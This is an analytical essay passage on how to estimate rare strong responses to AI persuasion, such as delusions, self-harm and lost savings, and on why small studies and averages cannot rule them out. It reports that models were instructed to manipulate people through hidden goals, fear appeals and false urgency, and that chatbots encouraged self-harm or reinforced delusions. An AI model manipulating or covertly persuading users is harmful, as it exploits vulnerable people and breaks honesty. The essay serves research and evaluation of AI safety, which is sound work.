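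Causal forests are much better suited to finding moderate differences between large groups. If a tenth of people responded 10 points more than everyone else because of traits the survey measured, a study the size of the running example would have a good chance of detecting the difference. Among 300 million users, that group would include 30 million people, so a developer would have good reason to look for it. For a later study, researchers could also use the forest's predictions to recruit people who seem especially susceptible.

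## Study designs that reach rarer responses

Researchers can study rare responses without trying to persuade tens of thousands of people by recruiting those who seem especially susceptible. They can also pool studies, treat apparent responders a second time, compare versions of a released product, or start with people who have already been harmed. Each design can miss strong responders, though not always the same ones.

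### Screening many people and treating a few

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people is a strong responder, and a short questionnaire flags 1% of people as susceptible, including 80% of all strong responders. Out of a million people, the questionnaire flags 10,000, including 80 of the 100 strong responders, so 0.8% of flagged people respond strongly. By the rule of three, researchers need to treat about 375 flagged people (3/0.008) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one strong response. To find that many, they have to screen about 37,500 people.

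That is more than the 30,000 people they would have to treat without a screen, because the screen misses a fifth of the responders. But at £12 an hour, two minutes of screening costs 40 pence per person, so the whole study would cost about £16,500 instead of £120,000.

Screening reduces the required sample far more when some people only appear to respond. With a background rate of 0.1%, an unscreened study needs 1.3 million people per arm. A study of flagged people needs about 960 per arm, which means screening 192,000.

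This assumes that flagged people answer as carefully as everyone else, but they may not. A questionnaire about loneliness, unusual beliefs and trust in AI will also flag people who say yes to everything. Such people made up about 7% of Pew's opt-in sample, which is several times the size of a flagged group of 1%. If the background rate among flagged people were 5%, the study would need about 9,900 of them per arm and would have to screen about 2 million people.

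Drug researchers call this approach enrichment. The FDA, which regulates drugs in the US, shows in its 2019 guidance how much enrichment can reduce sample size. If only a quarter of patients can respond and a test identifies them perfectly, a trial of unselected patients needs 16 times as many people as a trial of those who test positive. If the other patients respond, but half as strongly, the ratio drops to 2.6.

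A screen that catches few strong responders loses the advantage quickly. In this table, every screen flags 1% of people.

| Share of strong responders the screen catches | Rate among flagged people | People to treat for a 95% chance of one case | People to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 125 | 375 | 37,500 |
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

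The screen in the last row does no better than picking people at random.

Nobody knows in advance which row applies, and this matters most when the study finds no strong responders. If none of 375 flagged people responds strongly, the upper limit on the rate among flagged people is 1 in 125. Since flagged people make up 1% of the population, at most 1 person in 12,500 is both flagged and a strong responder. The study sets no limit on the rate among the other 99%. The limit for the whole population is therefore 1 in 10,000 if the screen catches 80% of strong responders, but 1 in 625 if it catches only 5%.

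Checking the screen would mean treating people it didn't flag. If it catches 80% of responders, about 1 in 50,000 unflagged people respond. Researchers would have to treat roughly 150,000 unflagged people to confirm a rate that low, five times as many as in the study the screen was supposed to replace.

A screen could come from existing observational data, as Ladhania, Haviland and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Learning and Testing Sub-groups with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. They searched a large set of insurance claims for groups of patients whose use of outpatient care was unusually strongly related to switching to a high-deductible plan, and kept only the groups in which the pattern reappeared in held-out data. People who switch plans may differ in other ways, so the claims can't show that the switch caused the difference in care. The method therefore tests the same groups in an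 experiment.

An AI developer could do something similar with its chat logs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The aim was to find certain kinds of conversation, such as those that could distort a user's picture of reality. Severe cases of each kind turned up in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, and they were more common where users showed signs of vulnerability. Those signs are a reasonable starting point for a questionnaire, though vulnerable people might also have held distorted beliefs before the conversation.

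### Pooling studies with a common outcome

Among the persuasion studies discussed so far that reported their sample sizes, seven of the largest had about 100,000 participants in total. If all of these participants had talked to a persuasive AI and none had responded strongly, the upper limit on the rate of strong responders would be about 1 in 33,000.

To do this calculation with real data, researchers would need each participant's ratings, not just the published averages, and a way to identify people who took part in several studies. The studies would also need the same threshold, the same delay before the final rating, and the same rules for removing careless answers. Some data could not be included, such as ratings on a five-point scale, which has no equivalent of a 50-point change.

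Experiments that share a protocol can still measure different outcomes. In all nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. But the finance experiments measured the share of an imaginary sum they would put into one of two funds, while the health experiments measured their preference between two invented supplements. A 50-point change in someone's view of a supplement they heard of ten minutes ago is not much like the same change on a policy they have opposed for years. The control conditions also differed in strength. The information cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which presented them as reviews from focus groups.

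In medicine, researchers can pool trials to study rare responses when the outcome is a clear diagnosis. Rotavirus vaccines protect infants from severe diarrhea but occasionally cause intussusception, in which the intestine folds in on itself. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2019) combined 25 randomized trials from 33 countries, with 200,594 participants, and found no increase in the risk of intussusception.

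Yet vaccination probably did raise the risk of intussusception. Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016) report in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* that monitoring after approval found about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in some countries, against a typical background rate of 74 per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, about 77 of the 104,647 vaccinated infants in the pooled trials would develop the condition within a year anyway. The two arms would typically differ by about a dozen cases by chance, while the vaccine would add perhaps five. A pooled persuasion study would have the same problem. With 50,000 people per arm and a background rate of 0.1%, it would have 80% power only if the excess were at least about 1 in 1,800.

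### Treating apparent responders again

If researchers invite apparent responders back and randomly assign them to conditions, the second round is an experiment of its own. The FDA guidance describes a trial of nifedipine, a drug for a form of angina, that needed only 28 patients because all of them already seemed to benefit. Researchers randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Five of the 15 on the placebo soon dropped out, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug.

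Researchers can retest apparent strong responders on new issues, since an argument can't be withdrawn once someone has heard it. Suppose they treat 100,000 people, with no control arm. Ten respond strongly, and about 100 others appear to because of a 0.1% background rate. All 110 return for one persuasive conversation and one neutral one, in random order. If the real responders respond every time and the false ones had made one-off errors, about ten people will respond strongly after the persuasive conversation and practically none after the neutral one. If the type of conversation made no difference, the chance that all ten would respond after the persuasive one rather than the neutral one would be 1 in 1,024.

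The first round would cost about £400,000, compared with around £10 million for an ordinary two-arm comparison with the same background rate. The neutral conversation also keeps people who habitually answer at random from biasing the result, since they are as likely to jump after it as after the persuasive one, though they still add noise.

This design finds people who respond repeatedly. If susceptible people respond only half the time, the first round finds five of the ten and the second confirms two or three of those, too few to be significant. Switching to a new issue could lower that number further, because someone open to arguments about vaccines may not be open to those about taxes.

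### Randomizing versions of a released product

A company with hundreds of millions of users can run experiments too large for any survey budget. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook randomly assigned about 61 million users to see a message about voting that showed their friends' faces, a plainer message, or nothing. Researchers matched some of the users to public voting records and found that the message with faces raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. In an experiment with 2,000 people per arm, an effect of that size would be about a quarter of the standard error.

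For a chatbot, the company would assign each user to one of two versions for some weeks and compare how often alarming events occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rough background rates. In a given week, an estimated 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one version raised the 0.07% rate by one person in 10,000, the company would need about 930,000 users per arm to detect the increase with 80% power. A company with 300 million users could easily do this. Detecting an increase of one in 100,000 would take 87 million users per arm.

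OpenAI compared its models before and after an update, without randomizing users, and estimated that the new model gave 65% fewer undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations. Such a comparison can be misleading if the users or the detection methods change in the meantime, and the company notes that future measurements may not be comparable for such reasons. The estimate also covers only the model's responses, and a study of strong responders has to measure what happened to the users.

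Randomization would remove the first problem but not the second. Chat logs don't contain bank transfers or hospital admissions, and someone in serious trouble may stop logging in. Automatic detectors of rare events also flag many people by mistake, and a version that encourages people to write more dramatically could trigger more flags without harming anyone.

There is also usually no arm without a chatbot, so if two versions each cause a strong response in one user in 10,000, comparing them shows no difference.

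### Working backwards from known cases

Researchers can begin with people who had a rare outcome and check what they were exposed to, instead of persuading people and waiting for the outcome to occur. The danger of RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, came to light this way. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo had intussusception, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction in the US, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with the condition, and health authorities suspended the vaccine's use.

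*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes the case–control study that followed. Investigators in 19 states searched hospital records for infants with intussusception and matched each one by age with four healthy infants born at the same hospital. They compared the vaccination records of the 429 cases and 1,763 controls. According to Yen and colleagues, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose, which came to roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The makers of the next two vaccines had to run trials of more than 60,000 infants each to rule out a risk of that size in advance, compared with about 2,200 infants in the case–control study.

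A study of chatbots might start with 200 people admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode and 800 similar people without one. Suppose 60 of the cases had used a chatbot intensively in the previous month, compared with 80 of the controls. The odds ratio is

(60/140) / (80/720) ≈ 3.9.

To turn this into a rate, the researchers also need to know how common such admissions are, because they chose how many cases and controls to include. If intensive use causes the whole difference, it accounts for about 74% of the cases among intensive users, who make up 30% of all cases. If there are 30 admissions per 100,000 people a year, the chatbot would then cause about 7 of them.

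This condition is much harder to satisfy here than it was for the vaccine. Infants don't get vaccinated sooner because their intestines are about to fold, but someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. In that case, the illness causes the intensive use. Doctors also record vaccination dates, but few medical records mention chatbots. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* describes a search for AI-related keywords in the behavioral health notes of patients with psychotic disorders at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Such a search can miss any patient whose clinician didn't ask about AI use.

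A self-controlled case series avoids some of these problems by comparing how often the outcome occurs shortly after the exposure with how often it occurs at other times in the same people's lives. Stable traits such as personality therefore can't explain the difference. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccine (Rotavac) in Indian infants* gives a required sample of 220 cases to detect a risk 1.75 times as high in the week after a dose. With chatbots, the exposure could be the start of heavy use or an update to the model. A crisis that prompts both heavy use and psychosis would still make the use look like the cause of the psychosis.

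### Why reports alone give no rate

Reports from users and families are the quickest source of cases for case–control studies. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts sent to a support group. Raters found delusional beliefs in 102 of them. Four described a death by suicide, and about one in six mentioned a lost job. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts only as an early warning, because people chose to report and nobody could verify a diagnosis.

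We can't tell from these accounts how common such harm is. ChatGPT was involved in 126 of them, and it has about 900 million weekly users. If everyone harmed had reported it, the rate would be about 1 in 7 million. If only one in 1,000 had, the rate would be about 1 in 7,000. Some of these people might also have become ill without a chatbot. The FDA gives similar warnings about its reporting system for drugs and other products. It says that a report doesn't prove the product caused the event, that some reports are duplicates, and that nobody can calculate from them how often an event occurs.

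Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a count rises if people report more, if more people use the system, or if the system becomes more harmful. They searched a public database for conversations in which an AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their estimate rose from two conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is based on only 12 entries, and nearly all of it must come from three broad ones, including one based on user statistics published by OpenAI.

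Mandatory reporting would help, but existing laws are narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither would cover a user who gave away her savings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a government system for reporting harm from AI, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme for reporting drug side effects.

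Developers know how many people use each version and for how long, which provides the missing denominator for estimating rates of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks them to share anonymized data on harmful cases and on worrying conversations that ended without harm, which could serve as controls.

### What researchers may not do to participants

No ethics committee should allow a study that looks for people who can be persuaded to hand over their savings, because a positive result would mean someone had done so. Experiments therefore use milder outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible. Their participants could give up at most a bonus of a few pounds, for charities and supplements that didn't exist. Everyone then watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it.

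The drawback is that the mild outcome may not predict the serious one. In a heart trial described in the FDA guidance, researchers selected patients whose irregular heartbeats had dropped by at least 70% on one of two drugs, because patients with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs more than doubled the death rate among these apparent responders. Similarly, a system that gets few people to give up £3 could still be dangerous to someone who trusts it after months of conversation.

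Stopping rules limit the harm when something goes wrong. In a follow-up to the heart trial, 19 patients on the drug died during the first phase compared with one on the placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. But a rare response would not produce such a clear difference between groups. If a persuasion study stops at its first serious case, and that case is the 3,000th person, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 800. Ending individual conversations when someone becomes distressed is also sensible, but it cuts off the responses the study is meant to detect.

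Ethics committees often require researchers to exclude vulnerable people. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people is a strong responder, and the excluded people are 2% of the population but half of the strong responders. The rate among everyone else is then about 1 in 20,000, so researchers would have to treat about 59,000 people instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one strong responder. A null result also wouldn't apply to the excluded people, who are most at risk.

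This conflicts with screening. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed people about their risk of psychosis and their use of AI, and similar questions might make a good screen. But a committee would probably want researchers to use the answers to protect the flagged people rather than to choose them for persuasion. As a compromise, researchers could give them conversations on harmless topics with a clinician available, but this again makes the outcome milder.

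Product experiments raise the problem of consent. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on the Reddit forum Change My View. After the forum's moderators made this public and objected, the researchers decided not to publish the results. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is hardly better consent, because few users would expect those terms to cover a test of which version causes more delusions.

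A developer can avoid deliberately making anyone worse off by randomizing only improvements. When a safer version is ready, a random half of users get it two weeks before the rest. The others keep their current version until then, and the developer can tell them that it releases updates in stages. Comparing the two groups measures how much harm the new version prevents, but not how much remains.

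## From a study's limit to a claim about deployed users

A study measures a rate among its participants, but a developer has to make decisions about users. If none of 2,000 treated people responds strongly, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of strong responders at 3 in 2,000. If the same limit applied to 100 million users, up to 150,000 of them could be strong responders.

| Treated people, none of whom respond strongly | Upper limit on the rate | Strong responders it allows per 100 million users |
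|---|---|---|
| 421 (as in the Gemini 3 Pro experiment) | 1 in 141 | 710,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 668 | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

The 150,000 is a ceiling and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The true number in the running example is 10,000 per 100 million.

The 95% confidence applies only to the rate among people like the participants. Multiplying the upper limit on that rate by the number of users assumes that the study recognized every strong response, that users respond as participants do, and that each user has one conversation like the one in the experiment. Errors in these assumptions can change the resulting ceiling far more than sampling error does.

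### Strong responses that don't look strong

Random variation in ratings can hide a strong response as well as imitate one. Suppose the conversation raises someone's rating by 50 points, but without the conversation she would have rated the policy 8 points lower the second time. Her rating then rises by only 42 points, and the study doesn't count her as a strong responder.

If ratings vary symmetrically, half of the people with an effect of exactly 50 points will show a rise of less than 50. If every strong responder had an effect of this size, the study would miss half of them, and the ceiling would double to 300,000 per 100 million users. Larger effects are easier to detect. If the correlation between ratings before and after is 0.8, a person with a 65-point effect has an 88% chance of showing a rise of at least 50.

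Researchers can't solve this by lowering the cutoff. A cutoff of 25 points would catch about 98% of people with a 50-point effect, but also about 12% of people with an ordinary 10-point effect, or more than 200 of the 2,000.

Researchers can at least be cautious about the large changes they do see by counting them as effects of the conversation when the cause is unclear. If two treated people rise by 50 points, counting both gives an upper limit of 1 in 318, or about 315,000 per 100 million users.

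### Who takes part

A random sample of users would justify the multiplication, but persuasion studies mostly recruit paid volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-working platforms, and the participants in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro experiment were UK members of Prolific. Someone who hasn't slept for three days and believes that strangers are watching her through her phone is unlikely to be filling in paid surveys, but she may well be talking to a chatbot.

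Suppose people in a crisis like this make up 1% of users but only 0.1% of participants. Two of the 2,000 treated people would belong to this group. If neither responds strongly, the upper limit on the group's rate of strong response is 78%, the solution to (1 − p)² = 0.05. That allows 780,000 strong responders from this group per 100 million users, about five times the original upper limit for all users. If the study includes nobody in crisis, it sets no limit on how many of them respond strongly.

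Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. Chen and colleagues did this to compare AI with a campaign ad against raising the minimum wage. An earlier group of Prolific participants had watched the ad, and its effect on them was 9.7 percentage points. Weighting that group to resemble the new one reduced the estimate to 5.9 points, even though the two groups differed only slightly on the ten traits measured in both surveys.

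If small differences between two groups from the same website can change an average this much, the difference between Prolific members and 100 million users could matter a great deal. Weighting adjusts only for traits that researchers measured, and it can't replace people who never took part.

### What changed between countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether results carry over from one place and topic to another. They randomly assigned about a third of their participants to read information cards and the rest to talk to Gemini 3 Pro, which they had given a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favor a risky investment fund. In half of the AI conversations, they told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they suggested no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone.

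Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective in finance, followed by public policy and then health. In health, people who talked to the AI when it had no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards.

Responses also differed by country for every outcome in all three subjects. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were significant, while most comparisons between the UK and the US were not. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than UK and US participants but were more willing to act, for example by giving up part of their bonus. A developer who predicted action from changes in belief would have ranked the countries in reverse order.

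Some of these differences may come from the materials, because the researchers used different policies and sums of money in each country. Either way, a developer with users in India can't rely on a British result.

This table shows the best limit each country's sample could have given if nobody had responded strongly. It assumes that two thirds of participants in each country talked to the AI.

| Country | Participants | People who talked to the AI | Best possible limit | Strong responders it allows per 100 million users |
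|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 3,749 | 2,500 | 1 in 834 | 120,000 |
| UK | 3,590 | 2,390 | 1 in 799 | 125,000 |
| India | 2,762 | 1,840 | 1 in 615 | 163,000 |

Pooling all three would lower the ceiling to about 44,000, but that ceiling would hold only if users were split among the countries in the same proportions as the participants.

The experiments may have made some people easier to persuade than they would be in ordinary use. Participants had to complete at least five exchanges with the AI and couldn't leave the browser window to check its claims, whereas real users can look things up or close the chat.

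But the experiments also left out situations in which very strong responses seem most likely. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as subjects for future research, along with personalized techniques that exploit vulnerable people.

### How many conversations, and of what kind

Most people use chatbots for tasks like writing an email or finding a recipe, and the chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade them. If only 5% of users ever have a conversation like the one in the experiment, the ceiling on strong responders falls from 150,000 to 7,500 per 100 million users.

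Repeated conversations can raise it much further if everyone faces a new risk each time, rather than the same few people responding every time. In an intermediate case, perhaps 1% of people are susceptible, and each has a 1% chance of responding strongly in any one conversation.

All three possibilities give the same rate in a study with one conversation per person. The table shows how many people per 100 million users would have responded strongly at least once.

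| Persuasive conversations per user | The same 1 in 10,000 people respond every time | 1% of people have a 1% chance each time | Everyone has a 1-in-10,000 chance each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 630,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | 9.5 million |

These figures use the true rate in the running example, which researchers wouldn't know in a real study. If we start instead from the upper limit of 1 in 668 and assume a fresh risk in each of 100 conversations, there could be up to about 14 million strong responders per 100 million users. The same finding of zero cases therefore gives a ceiling of 150,000 or 14 million, depending on whether each conversation carries a fresh risk, which a study with one conversation per person can't test.

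The table also assumes that the hundredth conversation is no more persuasive than the first. Trust might build up over months, or people might get bored with the chatbot's arguments.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on repeated exposure comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

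Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is good evidence about the average effect on political views. It also shows that we can't simply multiply the effect of one openly persuasive conversation by the number of conversations people have in ordinary use.

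The experiment provides much less evidence about strong responders. The covert chatbot's average effect, about 0.7 points on the running example's scale, could come entirely from 1 person in 74 moving 50 points. If the three groups were equal in size, about 1,050 people had the covert chatbot, so even finding no strong responders among them would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 350 on their share.

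The chatbot in the experiment also argued against what people already believed. Someone developing a delusion may be in more danger from a chatbot that agrees with her, and she will bring up the subject herself every day. An experiment on economic policy can't show how often people have such conversations or what happens to them as a result.

### Rates from real conversations

Developers can also count worrying conversations among actual users, which avoids the problem of unrepresentative volunteers. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 900 million weekly users, 0.07% is 630,000 people and 0.15% is 1.35 million.

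We can't tell from these figures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them would mention it in whatever they use for writing. The figure could be 0.07% whether ChatGPT caused none of these cases, or caused a third of them and the people worst affected had stopped logging in. To tell which, researchers need to know how common the same signs would be among similar people without the chatbot.

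ChatGPT plainly plays a part in users' emotional attachment to it, since nobody becomes attached to it without using it. But attachment can leave a user better or worse off, and the attachment rate counts both cases.

The analysis of Claude conversations described earlier found severe cases at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. These are rates of risky conversations, and the people in them may not have changed their minds. The rates are also per conversation, so the share of users affected depends on whether a few people had most of these conversations.

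Such rates can still provide a rough ceiling. If a detector caught every case of psychosis or mania that a chatbot caused, there couldn't be more of these cases in a week than people flagged. With OpenAI's estimate, the ceiling would be 70,000 per 100 million weekly users, about half the ceiling from a clean study of 2,000 people. But the detector would have to catch people who never mention their symptoms, and it wouldn't cover other harms, such as giving money to a fraudster. A randomized comparison of two product versions would better show what the chatbot causes.

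### Why rare model outputs are easier to predict

AI developers face a similar problem when they test what a model might write. A model that gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests may still give some when it answers billions of requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues predict such failures from much smaller tests. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model responds in a particular harmful way, for instance by sending the same request many times. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a predictable way as they test more requests. By extending this pattern, they could predict the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

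This works because researchers can send a model the same request many times, starting afresh each time. If a request has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, sending it 30,000 times gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can't do the same with a person, who can't be persuaded 30,000 times and would remember earlier attempts. Each participant gives one response, so a person with a 1% chance of responding strongly usually looks the same as a person with no chance. Researchers therefore can't estimate each person's probability, and without those estimates they have no pattern to extrapolate.

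Simulated users would make trials cheap again, but we would have to assume that they respond as people do. When Akbulut and colleagues had an AI play the participant, the persuading model used manipulative techniques more often than it did with real people. They think this is because simulated participants behave differently from people in conversation. If a simulation gets ordinary conversations wrong, we have little reason to trust its prediction of how the most unusual person in 10,000 would respond.

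Counting manipulative messages isn't a good substitute either. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked it to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the model was about equally successful at changing beliefs and behavior in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

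### How Google DeepMind uses persuasion studies

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. In March 2026, it described the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for its manipulation tests (Google DeepMind, 2026). Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed manipulation or related risks in documents about their models. Google DeepMind's reports, however, show especially clearly how a persuasion study is used in deciding whether to release a model.

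Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the dangerous capability level so that it has some warning before a model reaches that level. In the Gemini 3 Pro experiment, the AI did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. It did not do significantly better than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative techniques more often. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold.

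The comparison with the earlier model is weaker than it sounds. If 421 people talked to each model and about half of them changed their beliefs, the study would have 80% power only for differences of roughly 10 percentage points or more. The new model could be noticeably more persuasive on average without the study detecting it.

If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, it treats the model as though it might have. Whether a rare strong response should trigger this rule depends on the level's definition, which requires systematic changes that add expected harm on a severe scale. A response in one person in 10,000 is hardly systematic, but the expected harm across 300 million users could be large.

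Google DeepMind's framework addresses the number of users only after a model has reached a dangerous level, when the scale of a release is one of the factors the company may consider. A model below that level counts as an acceptable risk without an assessment of those factors. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier for some dangers, such as biological weapons, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It has not yet created one for manipulation.

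Manipulation seems to be getting more attention. The section on it in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is about 15 pages, compared with three pages for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The case for relying on averages

Developers have good reasons to measure averages. Google DeepMind's threshold covers people who misuse a model to influence others on a large scale, and someone trying to swing an election needs to shift many voters' views slightly. Akbulut and colleagues say they measure mild outcomes partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

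A rise in the average effect can also be a sign that strong responders have become more common. Suppose individual effects follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points, and one person in 10,000 has an effect of 50 points or more. If a new model raises the average to 12 points and the spread stays the same, the rate of strong responders doubles to about 1 in 4,900. A study the size of the running example would have a good chance of detecting the 2-point increase, although it couldn't detect the strong responders themselves.

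There is also some evidence that persuasion studies exaggerate real-world effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as influential as the studies suggest, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and finds no evidence that they are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. The eight-week experiment supports both arguments.

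These arguments justify using averages to judge mass persuasion, but they are much weaker evidence about rare responses. The bell curve calculation fails if strong responders are a separate group, such as people at risk of psychosis, because a new model could affect many more of them without changing the average. An election result also would not show whether a model had ruined the lives of 10,000 of its 100 million users.

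A developer could reasonably reply that no affordable study before release would find these people, so it makes more sense to look for them afterward. Google DeepMind says it monitors incidents after release and may revise its assessments in response. Relying on monitoring for this is sensible, provided it can detect harm to individual users and the company doesn't present the study before release as evidence that such harm is rare.

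### Wording the claim

Suppose a developer runs the experiment in the running example with UK adults, and no treated person's rating rises by 50 points or more. The developer has 300 million users and might write:

> In a randomized study of 4,000 people, our model caused no extreme changes of opinion. This shows that extreme persuasion is not a risk for our users.

The 4,000 participants include 2,000 controls, who never had the persuasive conversation. The claim doesn't define "extreme change", and it equates a rate too low for the study to detect with zero. It also generalizes from participants to users without mentioning any difference between them.

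The same result supports this claim:

> We randomly assigned 2,000 UK adults from a paid survey website to one 14-minute text conversation in which our model argued for a government policy. Immediately afterward, none of them rated their agreement 50 or more points higher than before on a 0–100 scale. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 668 people like them would show such a rise after one conversation. If each of our 300 million users had one such conversation and responded like the participants, up to about 450,000 could show a rise this large. We did not test people in a mental health crisis, users in other countries, repeated conversations, or actions such as sending money.

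The 95% confidence applies to the 1 in 668 but not to the 450,000, because nobody has measured how closely users resemble the participants. A larger study could lower the 1 in 668, but applying the new rate to users would still require assuming that they resemble the participants.
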